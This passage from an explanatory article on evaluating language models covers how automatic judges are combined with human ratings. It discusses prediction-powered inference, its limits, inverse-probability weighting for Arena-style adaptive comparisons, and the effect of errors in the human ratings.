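| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

With shared rates, the correction made the judge's error worse in both subjects. In biology, it put Gemma 33 points behind when Gemma was ahead. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the biology interval was then more than 100 points wide.

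The prediction-powered estimate was nearly right in maths. In biology it favoured the correct system, but its interval missed the true difference. Fiedler also tried a second judge, and tested each judge with twice as many human labels. Three of the four biology intervals were too high. All four compare the same two systems on the same questions, so they are not independent. In theory, the method has no consistent bias when people label a random sample, and in Fiedler's simulations its coverage stayed near 95% even with weak judges. Plausible explanations for the misses are an unlucky sample or some difference between the labelled questions and the rest.

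Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each system before reusing a correction, and treating a clear difference between systems as a warning. This requires human labels for every system, which removes much of the saving. Even a small difference in *J* can make the comparison misleading when two systems are nearly equal. In maths, the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead.

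### A limit of twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that adding a model judge is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. For right-or-wrong grades, a short calculation shows how such a limit arises when the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the system it grades.

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of them. The most useful judge with that many errors rejects all 100 wrong answers and also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and its correlation with the true grades is 0.67. The square of this is 0.44, so the judge can save at most 44% of the human ratings. If the system and judge both have an error rate of *e*, below one half, the largest possible saving is

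$$\rho^2_{\max} = \frac{1-2e}{2(1-e)}$$

This is always less than one half, so using the judge can never help more than doubling the number of human ratings would. It usually helps less. If the judge accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, it makes the same number of errors but saves only 20%.

The limit matters most when the best available model is grading a system as strong as itself. It doesn't apply when the judge is much more accurate than the system, for instance because it has the correct answers. The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment had the correct answers and were right 96.5% of the time. If a judge that accurate graded a system with 80% accuracy, and the judge's errors were split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, it could reduce the number of human ratings needed by about 79%.

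Noisy human ratings limit how many ratings even a perfect automatic judge can save. If answers and raters contribute equally to the variation in ratings, a judge that scores every answer's true quality exactly explains only half of the variance, so the squared correlation ρ² is 0.5 and the judge can save at most half of the ratings. Collecting several ratings per answer would raise the correlation, but if the total number of ratings is fixed, it doesn't improve precision with a perfect judge and reduces it with an imperfect one.

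### Choosing what people rate next

All of these methods assume that the answers people rate are chosen at random. But an evaluator may prefer to send people the doubtful cases, or to choose each comparison based on earlier votes. Suppose a judge marks 500 of 1,000 answers as doubtful. The doubtful answers have a true average score of 60%, and the other 500 have a true average of 95%. If people rate 200 of the doubtful answers and 50 of the others, the plain average of their ratings is 67%, although the true average for all 1,000 answers is 77.5%.

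Weighting each rating by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this. Each doubtful answer had a 40% chance, so its rating counts 2.5 times, while the others had a 10% chance, so their ratings count 10 times. The weighted average is 77.5%. This works only if the evaluator knows these probabilities and every answer has some chance of selection.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this weighting with prediction-powered inference for sites like Arena (formerly LMArena), which choose the two models each visitor compares. Votes alone don't give such sites enough precision. In October 2026, the votes on Arena's mathematics leaderboard were consistent with the first-place model ranking anywhere from 1 to 29.

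The researchers simulated a ranking of ten models with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge evaluated. They tried four ways of choosing pairs, all of which picked a pair completely at random 10% of the time. The intervals were meant to have 90% coverage, and the table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 differences between models.

| How the site mostly chose pairs | Ordinary prediction-powered method | Weighted method |
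|---|---|---|
| From the current top five | 0% | 88% |
| Models with similar scores | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 86% | 87% |
| A version of Arena's 2025 rule | 17% | 88% |

The ordinary method did well only under the 2024 rule, which chose all pairs about equally often. When the pairs came mostly from the top five, the weighted method's intervals were also 19% narrower on average than weighted intervals from votes alone.

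That gain may be smaller with real voters. The "human" votes came from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and Sargent and colleagues had adjusted the judge to match those votes. The two programs could easily agree more closely with each other than either does with people. The ordinary method's poor coverage doesn't depend on where the votes came from, because it results from ignoring how the site chose the pairs.

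With a good automatic judge, a site can show costly or unpopular comparisons less often, but it can't stop showing them. Sargent and colleagues proved that when votes are noisy and the chance of choosing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision. The judge can't make up for the missing votes, because without them there is nothing to check it against.

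### Errors in the human ratings

Prediction-powered inference corrects an automatic metric towards the human ratings, so it also carries over any errors the raters share. If careless grading on GENIE lowers a system's score from 86% to 79%, the combined estimate is also around 79%, even if the automatic judge gave the correct 86%. The correction treats the seven-point gap as the judge's error.

Differences between workers also reduce the benefit. If 20 workers rate ten of the 200 answers each, and two ratings by the same worker have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the human score is 3.0 points instead of 2.2. The judge's scores don't reflect which answers went to a strict worker, so using them lowers the standard error only to 2.8. An interval that ignores the clustering by worker would be too narrow, because it would use a standard error of 1.8.

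Workers who secretly copy the judge model cause a worse problem, because the estimated correlation rises and the interval narrows while the score moves towards the judge's scores. It is therefore better to spend the money on 200 carefully supervised ratings than on 300 doubtful ones, since the correction applies errors in the human ratings to every answer the judge has scored.
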